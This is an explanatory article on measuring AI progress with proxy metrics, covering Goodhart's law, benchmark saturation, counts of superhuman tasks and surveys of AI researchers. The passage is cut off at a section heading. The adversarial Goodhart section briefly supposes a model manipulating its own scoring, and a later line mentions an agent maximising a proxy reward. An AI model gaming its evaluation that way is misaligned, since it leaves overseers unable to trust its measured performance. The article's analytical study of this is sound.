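# Measuring AI progress with proxy metrics, and why counts of superhuman tasks can mislead

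## What a progress metric stands in for, and how it can fail

A progress metric for artificial intelligence (AI) is a quantity that people track over time to judge how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. Developers use these metrics to compare models and decide when to release one, governments use them when writing rules, and forecasters use them to predict when future systems will arrive. Most of the numbers come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that many systems attempt under the same conditions. The result is usually a percentage. For example, a model might solve 62 per cent of the problems, up from 40 per cent for the previous year's model.

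People want to know what an AI system can do on all the tasks that no test includes, but they can't measure this directly. Instead, they look at its answers to particular questions and infer an underlying capability that would account for its scores on many tasks. The score is a proxy metric, which means that people measure it in place of the quantity that matters. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore distinguishes the "instrument indication" (the raw benchmark score) from the "measurement outcome" (the inferred trait).

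Inferring a model's abilities from its benchmark score requires a theory of what the benchmark measures. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, contrast general-purpose language models with an algorithm that screens patients for a rare disease. The screening algorithm has a clear standard, which is to catch the disease when a patient has it and raise few false alarms among the patients a clinic will actually see. But a question in MMLU-Pro, a test of general understanding and reasoning, may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a language model's higher score doesn't show which of them improved.

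A proxy can also look reasonable while differing greatly from what it stands in for. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study of which entries in a medical record best predict a stroke. Colonoscopies and benign breast lumps were among the strongest predictors. The records contained billing codes for strokes rather than the strokes themselves, and the model had largely learned to identify people who go to the doctor a lot.

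How good a proxy has to be depends on its use. To rank models, a metric only has to put them in the right order and clearly separate the best ones. Detecting a milestone, such as the first system to match physicians at diagnosis, requires a threshold fixed in advance and a sound human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. Measuring the speed of progress is harder, because a rise from 20 to 30 per cent would have to represent as much improvement as a rise from 80 to 90, and percentage scores don't guarantee that. Forecasting a date requires both a meaningful measure of speed and a trend that continues beyond the existing data. A metric that ranks models well can therefore mislead people who use it to measure speed.

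The usual metric for milestones is a threshold metric, which records only whether performance has passed a set level, such as a human's score or a fully correct answer. The superhuman count is a sum of threshold metrics, giving the number of tasks on a list at which AI outperforms people.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting a monetary quantity that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases, according to Thomas and Uminsky, the relationship then broke down. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The most familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which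 is about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's sentence describes a correlation that breaks down when somebody acts on it. Strathern's is looser, and people now apply it to almost any disappointing metric. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) concede that the term may have become ambiguous, and they reserve "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation collapses the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four ways this happens.

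Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and the only unavoidable one. Selecting for a high score selects for ability, but also for anything else that raised the score. If a laboratory trains a hundred versions of a model and publishes the one with the best benchmark result, it has selected partly for skill and partly for lucky guesses, so that version will tend to score lower on a fresh test.

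In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Suppose 3 per cent of a benchmark's answer key is wrong. Through most of the range, a better score means a better model. But a model that answered every question correctly would score only 97 per cent, so one that scores 99 must be reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a teacher who drills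 pupils in test-taking technique, after which their scores on two tests become less correlated.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Developers who know that buyers and journalists read a leaderboard have a reason to report only the favourable runs, or to train on questions that resemble the test. The model itself could, in principle, be the second party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged 2022 models too weak to manipulate their own scoring, and warned that its fitted curves might break down once models were strong enough to do so.

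### The measure as goal plus error

The effect of selection is easiest to see if we write the measure as the goal plus an error, $M = G + \xi$. Educational testers have used this equation since the early twentieth century. In their classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages zero and does not vary with ability. Jo and Wilson point out that anyone who reports a model's average benchmark score relies on this theory, usually without saying so.

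Suppose a hundred candidate models have true scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a benchmark adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top scorer will score about 11 points above the average, and about 9 of those points will be real. The real share equals $\rho^2$, the square of the correlation between measure and goal, which is 0.8 here. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a preprint on the physics and economics of AI, uses the same split to stress that the wasted part, which comes from noise, grows without limit as the number of candidates goes up. The real part also grows without limit, in the same proportion. Under normal errors, picking the highest scorer is still the right choice.

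But the quality of the proxy depends on which models are being compared. If the hundred candidates are near-copies of one another, with true scores that spread by only 1 point, the same benchmark with the same noise puts the winner 5 to 6 points ahead of the average, and only about 1 of those points is real. A test can therefore separate generations of models well and still be nearly useless for choosing among the best current models.

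Assuming that errors are normally distributed is optimistic, because very large normal errors almost never occur. An error is heavy-tailed when the chance of a large value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how the average goal value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, the average keeps rising. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently thinner, the average approaches what it would be with no selection. A very high score can come from exceptional ability or from a very large error, and if such errors are much more common than such ability, the candidates at the very top are ordinary ones with very large errors.

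*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models increasingly strict selection on an imperfect measure of a goal. The goal's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the measure's error has a power-law tail. As selection tightens, the expected goal value rises, then drops sharply back to the unselected average. Among the top scorers, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative for a while. This happens because weaker candidates need a larger error to pass the threshold, and with power-law errors, a larger minimum error also means a larger expected overshoot. The weaker candidates that pass therefore score higher on average than the stronger ones.

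From this the paper derives a rule of thumb, which is to keep at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the candidates, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9 that means about the top half, and with 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Safely picking the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are alarming, but they depend on one set of assumptions. If the errors are normally distributed, the paper's corresponding formula, at a correlation of 0.99, allows selection down to roughly one candidate in fifty billion before the measure stops being informative. If both the errors and the goal have power-law tails, the problem in the paper's worked case begins only at around one candidate in four million.

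In the results just described, both papers assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, little changes. The correlation among top scorers fades to zero while the goal keeps rising, an outcome they call benign. But they also construct a heavy-tailed error, tied to the goal, for which selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. This is the opposite of what the independent case suggests, so the error's tail alone doesn't determine whether selection helps or harms the goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gets a curve of the same general shape by a different route. For an agent that maximises a proxy reward, the proxy helps while the agent's capabilities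 are limited enough and leads to disaster beyond that.

It is much less clear how benchmark errors behave. Kwa and colleagues examined tails only in two open reward models of modest size (models that score text for training). Most of their checks were consistent with light tails and one was ambiguous. A benchmark percentage cannot exceed 100, so theorems about unlimited scores are only a rough guide to how benchmarks behave. Errors from lucky guesses average out over several hundred questions and should be close to normally distributed. Leaked questions, however, may add tens of points to the score of a model that saw them in training while most models gain nothing. In the theorems, rare, large errors like these are the kind that make a proxy fail.

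Jo and Wilson argue that the errors of AI systems are often systematic. Adding more questions of the same kind will not remove such errors. Scores shift with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding instructions, and a benchmark typically phrases each question only one way. The $\xi$ in the equation then contains a bias that nobody has estimated.

### Gamed metrics and insensitive ones

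In all these cases, optimising for a measure weakens its established link to what it stands in for. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the capability it is meant to detect. Training on leaked items, selective reporting and tuning to the raters' preferences all weaken that correlation by raising scores without improving the capability.

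A metric can also fail when nobody games it. Suppose a test has a pass mark of 90 and the metric records only whether a model passes. Over three years a model's score improves from 20 to 85, and the metric shows a fail each year. In the fourth year the model scores 92 and the metric shows a pass. Because the metric doesn't register changes below 90, it would be wrong to read the three fails as a lack of progress, or the pass as sudden progress.

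When a metric is insensitive in part of its range, the failure fits Goodhart's law only loosely. The metric never tracked its target there, so pressure on the metric did not break the relation. The observer assumed that a relation that holds in one range also holds in another. The closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme is a form of extremal Goodhart they call a change in regime, which they illustrate with wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the gauges were built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and extrapolation is the mistake here too. But in true extremal Goodhart, selection on the proxy moves the system out of the familiar range, whereas with an insensitive metric, ordinary progress does.

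Insensitivity at the top of the range is called saturation. Scores are so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by checking whether the gap between the best and the fifth-best model is small relative to the statistical uncertainty of the scores, and whether the scores are near the highest level that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but well short of that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may make it useful again. Reaching a human's score is not the same as saturation, because models above that score may still differ measurably.

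By Akhtar and colleagues' index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks show high or very high saturation. The exact count depends on a judgement about uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions where the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth 88, this gives an index of 0.94 out of 1, or "very high". Counting all 1,000 questions at full weight would give 0.13, or "low". The rankings of benchmarks under the two settings correlate at 0.92, but only 18 per cent of the benchmarks keep the same label. The paper's abstract also reports that saturation increases with age, but Akhtar and colleagues call the difference modest and not statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the study's figures as 54.5 per cent for benchmarks over five years old and 42.9 per cent for those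 under two.

If gaming through leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, benchmarks with hidden questions should take longer to saturate, but the study found little sign that they do. Models may therefore saturate benchmarks mostly through real improvement, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rely on. Gaming and insensitivity need different remedies in any case. New, unseen questions will expose a gamed score, but a metric that cannot register improvement in the range where the models are needs harder tasks or finer marking.

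Threshold metrics change only when a result crosses the threshold, so they miss all other changes and make the threshold an obvious target. Thomas and Uminsky describe how hospitals responded when England's health service set waiting-time targets for emergency departments in the 2000s. Some cancelled operations to draft in extra staff, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Officially, 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but a survey of patients put the figure at 69 per cent. A developer who wants to announce that its system beats people on a list of tasks has a similar reason to work on the few where the system is a point or two short, which would raise the count of superhuman tasks with very little change in general ability.

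## Counting the tasks on which AI beats people

In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human ability as a landscape, with higher ground for the things people do better, and computers as water slowly rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the mountain peaks. The count of superhuman tasks corresponds to the flooded area, and underlying capability to the water level. Both tend to rise, but growth in the count doesn't show how much capability has grown, because the area flooded by each metre of water depends on the shape of the land. If most of the land is a plateau ten metres up, a rise from nine metres to eleven floods nearly all of it, after the first nine metres flooded almost none.

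### How a count responds to steady progress

A small model puts numbers on this. Suppose AI capability, $c$, starts at zero and rises by exactly one unit a year. Each task on a long list has a human threshold, which is the capability at which AI starts to outperform people. The count is the share of thresholds below $c$. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

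$$N(c) = \Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the mean at 10, AI passes people on half the tasks in year 10, however widely the thresholds spread. The years before and after look very different, though.

| Year (= capability) | Count, $\sigma = 1$ | Count, $\sigma = 2$ | Count, $\sigma = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 23% |
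| 8 | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| 9 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 12 | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 13 | 99.9% | 93% | 77% |

An observer in year 8 might draw a straight line through the last two readings to predict when the share will reach 50 per cent. The true wait is two years. If the standard deviation is 1, the line rises by 2.1 percentage points a year and gives a wait of about 22 years. The same method gives 3.7 years if the standard deviation is 2, and about 2.3 years if it is 4. Capability rises at the same speed in all three cases, so the size of the error depends only on how tightly the human thresholds cluster.

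The growth of the count is the product of two things:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = f(c)\,\frac{dc}{dt}.$$

Here $f(c)$ is the density of thresholds at the current level of capability. A count can therefore speed up because AI is improving faster, or because AI has reached a stretch where many thresholds lie close together. In the first column, the count rises by 34 points between years 9 and 10, sixteen times as much as between years 7 and 8. Someone who had only the count could easily report a sixteenfold acceleration, even though AI was not improving any faster.

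After the midpoint, a straight-line forecast overestimates progress instead of underestimating it. A line through years 9 and 10 reaches 100 per cent a year and a half later, when the actual count is only 93 per cent. On a list of a thousand tasks, AI typically beats people on the last one in about year 13. With a standard deviation of 4, that happens in about year 23, so a wider spread of thresholds gives earlier warning but a much longer wait until AI beats people on every task.

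An observer who assumes a normal distribution can predict better than one who extends the raw counts in a straight line. A count of 0.1 per cent in year 7 is three standard deviations below the mean, and 2.3 per cent in year 8 is two below. A line through those two points reaches the mean in year 10, which is the right answer. This works only if the assumed shape is right and the list is long enough to show such small shares. On a list of 39 tasks with a standard deviation of 1, the expected number passed is 0.05 in year 7 and 0.9 in year 8. If the thresholds are independent draws, there is a four in ten chance that the count is still zero in year 8, which would leave the observer with no slope to extend.

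### How far apart the human thresholds lie

Whether real counts lag badly is therefore an empirical question. AI Impacts (2020), a research project led by Katja Grace, estimated how long AI took to go from beginner level to the level of the best people in several games and one image recognition test.

| Task | AI reaches beginner level | AI passes the top human standard | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
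| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best record of AI progress, because players and programs both have Elo ratings, which estimate strength from the results of games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating ever recorded at 2882. A 1957 program played at around 800. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, when the best human rating was 2851. A metric that recorded only whether a program outranked every person would have shown no change for those 49 years, during which programs gained about 2,100 points, or 43 a year. By 2020 the best program had gained about another 650 points, or 47 a year, so the average pace was much the same before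 and after programs overtook people.

The early part of that record is weak because the 1957 rating comes from a graph by Moravec for which AI Impacts could find no source. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts its series in 1984, when the strongest program on a Swedish rating list was rated 1631, and shows a program called Shredder passing human level by 2005. Together with the 1957 figure, these ratings suggest that gains were slower before 1984 than afterwards, but the Swedish list covers programs for small computers and probably understates what larger machines could do in 1984.

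The other histories are less exact. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) treats this match as the point when AI crossed the human range, but describes its data as somewhat unreliable. Early Go programs rarely entered tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses informed guesses to infer that they played at beginner level by 1987. According to AI Impacts, AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a strategy video game.

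AI crossed the measured human range in image recognition in three years, which may owe as much to the shortness of that range as to the speed of AI. The lower end comes from five untrained people who took the test for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), with a median accuracy of 81 per cent. The upper end is the 5.1 per cent error rate of the better of two trained annotators. Nobody practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories as chess masters practise chess, so the true top of the human range is unknown and probably higher. Many other tasks have no usable range because, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, researchers sometimes test programs only against experts.

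These crossing times describe the gap between weak and strong performers on a single task. A count of superhuman tasks therefore depends heavily on which people AI is compared with (discussed in the next section). In chess, using a champion instead of a beginner as the standard moves the threshold by half a century. The model, however, depends on the gap between different tasks when the standard of performer stays the same.

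The same dates give a rough idea of the spread. By the top human standard, AI passed people on the four tasks in 1994, 2006, 2015 and 2017, a standard deviation of about nine years. By the beginner's standard, it passed them on two tasks in the 1950s, on a third by 1987 and on the last in 2012. Under either standard, a count over these tasks would have climbed slowly for decades rather than staying flat and then rising suddenly. This is the wide case in the model, where extrapolating the count does little harm.

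Four tasks are very few, however, and researchers built separate programs for each one. The dates when those programs overtook people depend partly on when researchers put effort into draughts, chess or Go. A general-purpose language model improves on hundreds of tasks at once and may overtake people on them at dates much closer together, but the history of game programs isn't enough to tell whether it will.

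### Milestones in surveys of AI researchers

Researchers' forecasts cover a longer and more varied list of tasks. AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results of the latest survey in September 2026.

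The 2016 survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech, writing a high-school essay that earns high marks and winning the World Series of Poker. By 2023 the list had grown to 39. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that the survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed years. For each task, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the distributions.

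In the median answers from 2016, listed by Levermore (2023), the panel put the even-odds date of 15 of the 32 tasks at exactly ten years. If AI had achieved every task on its median date, the count would have risen from 13 of 32 after nine years to 28 after ten. The jump is partly an artefact, because people favour round numbers when they are unsure. Even so, the researchers did not expect the milestones to be spread evenly over fifty years. In 2023, too, they put the even-odds date of 33 of the 39 tasks within the next ten years. The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the six exceptions, which range from replicating a good machine-learning paper, at 12 years, through wiring a new house, at 17, to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, at 27.

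Levermore also checked how the 2016 forecasts had fared by February 2023. He estimated that the panel had expected AI to reach about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and judged that it had reached 10. The panel was less accurate about which milestones AI would reach. Of the eight that the panel had given at least even odds, AI had reached four: winning at poker, sorting long lists, grouping unfamiliar objects and answering factual questions. It had not reached the other four, which were playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes and folding laundry. AI had also reached six of the 24 milestones that the panel had thought less likely, including writing simple Python code and transcribing speech.

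Levermore assessed the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21. Multiplying all its waiting times by 1.5 would have raised the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29. When he shuffled the dates at random among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests that the panel knew something about the order of the milestones as well as the overall pace. The evidence is modest, because the last figure comes from a single shuffle and the method rounds probabilities down to the nearest one that the panel gave.

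The later surveys are harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved to later dates. Part of this shift is probably due to the survey's design. Respondents say how many years away a task is, so they can't give a past date, and the survey keeps old tasks on the list even if AI has already done them. The 2016 panel's median dates for eight tasks fell before early 2022, so anyone who still gave a positive number of years for those tasks in the summer of 2022 had to give a later date.

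A commenter on the forum version of Levermore's analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, objected that the 2022 respondents had predicted a five-year wait for several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and for at least one that AI had clearly already reached. The commenter concluded that the earlier panel had been lucky, and one survey's good total can't rule that out.

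Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Over the same period, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The survey defines this as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which would be a superhuman count of 100 per cent. Respondents gave separate forecasts for when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

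| Answers given in | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, and the rest come from Grace and colleagues. The two columns should be close, since occupations are made up of tasks, but they have differed by more than fifty years in every survey. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. One possible explanation comes from the model, in which the date a count reaches 100 per cent depends entirely on the hardest item. People who answered the question about occupations may have had harder items in mind, because they had first considered surgeons and three other jobs, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

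Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. In 2023, respondents who gave a year for even odds on all tasks put it 17 years away, whereas the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. A similar gap appears for single milestones. In 2016 the median respondent expected the chance of an AI-written top-forty song to reach 50 per cent in ten years, but when the question asked for the chance of one within ten years, the median answer was 27.5 per cent. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest sample, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

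### Narrow systems and crossings that come early

The model with a single rising water level leaves out the uneven progress seen across the tasks in the 2016 forecasts. By Levermore's assessment, AI had moved faster than the panel expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. If engineers can raise performance on one task without raising it elsewhere, a count of superhuman tasks may overstate general ability as well as understate it.

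Suppose a list has 100 tasks, with thresholds centred on 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and general capability is 5. A general system cannot yet beat people at any of the tasks, but engineers have built a separate special-purpose program for each of ten tasks, and these programs do beat people, so the count is 10 per cent. An observer who assumes that the count reflects general capability would infer a capability of 8.7 and expect AI to beat people at half the tasks within a year and a quarter. At the assumed rate of progress, a general system would take about five years to reach that point.

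Chess is the standard example. In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess, because everyone who played it could think. The 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox* describes how decent chess programs later came from methods that had little to do with general intelligence. A person who plays chess at a 2900 rating can also hold a conversation and plan a journey, while the chess program Rybka could only play chess. Inferring other skills from one skill relies on how skills go together in people, so the inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill in another way.

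Charts of AI scores passing a human line invite a similar mistake. The best-known design comes from Douwe Kiela and colleagues, who in 2021 plotted several benchmarks on one graph with human performance at zero and the first recorded AI score at minus one. Our World in Data, a statistics website, and *Time* magazine later published versions of it. Line after line climbs steeply through zero, and the more recent ones are close to vertical. Each line shows

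$$y = \frac{s-h}{h-s_0},$$

where $s$ is the latest AI score, $h$ the human score and $s_0$ the first AI score on that benchmark.

The steepness of a line therefore depends on how far the first AI score was below the human score. Suppose people score 90 on two tests, and the first AI system scores 40 on one and 80 on the other. A gain of five points raises the first line by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. A test introduced when AI is already close to human scores will give a steep line even if progress is no faster than before. Because these charts include scores below the human line, readers can see a system approaching it, which a bare count wouldn't show. But most people remember the number of crossings, and crossing zero means only that a system has matched somebody's score on that test.

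*The AI Progress Paradox* raises a more basic objection to the *Time* chart. Its tasks, which include handwriting recognition, reading comprehension and code generation, are similar in ways that their variety hides. A new employee could start on any of them without background information, and a qualified person could finish each item in a few minutes without going back to revise. On this view, when AI passes people on several of these tasks, it may have repeated one accomplishment several times. If the results on $n$ tasks all correlate with one another at $r$, their average contains as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent tasks. Eight tasks that correlate at 0.9 therefore contain about as much information as 1.1 independent tasks.

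However, a rise in general ability would also improve performance on many tasks together. Correlated progress on similar tasks is consistent with either a broad or a narrow advance, and the chart doesn't show which one occurred. Testing different kinds of task, such as work that takes weeks or depends on knowing an organisation's history, could distinguish them. The essay's judgement of what language models lacked in 2023 doesn't carry over to later systems, but its point about the list does. If all the listed tasks are alike, beating people at more of them is little evidence of ability at other kinds of task.

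The essay also explains that lists tend to leave out hard tasks because some parts of a problem appear only as people solve the earlier parts. Nobody learns how a driverless car handles windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it has to drive a great many miles before it meets a fire crew blocking the road. By 2023 driverless cars had travelled millions of miles, and one had driven into wet concrete. Avoiding wet concrete probably would not have been on a 2007 checklist of driving skills. Because the missing tasks are mostly hard ones, the share of the list that AI has completed overstates the share of the whole problem it has solved.

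### What a count is good for

People still use counts despite these objections, partly because counts are easier to understand than subtler measures. Anyone can understand that AI has passed 10 of 32 milestones, but a 15-point rise in capability on a fitted scale means little to someone who doesn't know how the scale was built.

Counts can also show within a few years whether forecasters were right. In 2016, researchers predicted that machines would outperform people at everything around 2061. They won't know for a long time how accurate that was, but Levermore could score their milestone forecasts after six and a half years. He points out that it is uncertain whether skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones.

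In practice, it can be hard to judge whether a milestone has been met. Levermore's 90 per cent interval for the number of milestones that had happened ran from 7 to 15, so two reasonable judges could have disagreed by a factor of two. For instance, about three months after the release of ChatGPT, he judged that AI had not yet met the high-school essay milestone. The survey's definition of "feasible" adds to the uncertainty, because a laboratory might be able to do something that it has never tried or announced. It would be easier to check whether anyone has publicly done a task, but milestones that nobody tried to reach would then be counted late or never, as may be the case with superhuman Angry Birds.

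The strongest argument for counts is that they can track when AI could replace workers. An employer deciding whether to replace a telephone agent with software needs to know whether the software does the job well enough and costs less. Software that is nine-tenths as good as it needs to be may replace nobody. Because substitution happens at thresholds, a well-chosen count comes close to measuring it directly. If human thresholds do cluster as in the first column of the model, the effect on jobs will also stay near zero for years and then arrive within two or three. The flat early count would accurately record how many people AI could replace. A measure of the water level would show steady progress throughout, but not when AI would start to replace people.

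Economic forecasts that start from lists of tasks rely on this link, which a later section tests against actual work. The benchmark charts support it less well than the surveys do, because a benchmark's human baseline doesn't include cost, while the survey's definition requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

Even someone who cares only about replacement needs warning of it, and a count alone gives little. Publishing how far AI is below the threshold on each remaining task would fix this. In year 8 of the model's first column, AI has passed people on 2.3 per cent of tasks. It is within one year of passing them on another 14 per cent, and between one and two years away on a further 34 per cent. From those last two figures, an observer could see that AI will pass people on about half the tasks within two years, provided that the distances are in units that mean the same thing for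 every task.

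## Choosing the tasks, the people and the test conditions

The model in the previous section has a fixed list of tasks and a fixed human threshold for each. In practice, somebody draws up the list, recruits the people and decides what they and the AI system may use. Any of these choices can determine whether a given performance counts as superhuman.

### What a task list samples

Suppose a list has ten tasks and AI beats people on four of them, one of which is translation. If the compilers replace translation with ten language pairs, and AI is ahead on all ten, the share of tasks on which AI is ahead rises from 40 per cent to 68 per cent (13 of 19). If they instead split a task on which people are ahead, such as running a laboratory, into ten parts, and people are ahead on all ten, the share falls to 21 per cent (4 of 19). The AI systems are the same in both cases. If AI were ahead on seven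 of the laboratory's ten parts, the share would be 58 per cent (11 of 19), but AI might still be unable to run the laboratory.

Compilers can limit this by setting a rule for what counts as a separate task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on a set of puzzle games for testing AI, treats two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This rule works for games, whose solutions can be written as programs, but it has no obvious equivalent for jobs. Weighting each job task by the hours people spend on it would help, because splitting a task would then split its weight.

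Even with sensible units, a list of tasks may not represent any tasks outside it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences, then used a keyword search to reduce these to 2,189 and a language model to reduce them to 522. Finally, 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

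| What the benchmark does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Picks at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Marks at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
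| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness. The lack of random sampling matters because a score on questions chosen because they were convenient may not carry over to others. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that bars calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

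These percentages are approximate. When a second expert read 46 of the articles, the two readers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. But disagreements between readers can't explain such a wide gap between exact matching and human rating.

Exact matching is popular because it is cheap. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do in several hours. Writing good tasks is expensive even when a program grades the answers. Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports one engineer's estimate that a set of 1,000 coding tasks costs nearly $15 million,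 with 60 hours of work per task, and that about a third of the tasks need replacing every year. Paying experts to judge every answer from every new model would add to that cost.

Choosing tasks that are easy to mark also favours AI. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. A task that a program can mark provides that feedback during training. The tasks that are easiest to put on a list are therefore likely to be among those on which AI improves fastest, and a count of them will overstate how well AI does work that a program can't mark.

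The ARC Prize Foundation does the opposite, choosing games that are easy for people and hard for AI. It tested 414 candidate games on members of the public and kept 135, considering only those that at least two people had solved completely. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games follows from this selection rule and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

### Which people, and on what terms

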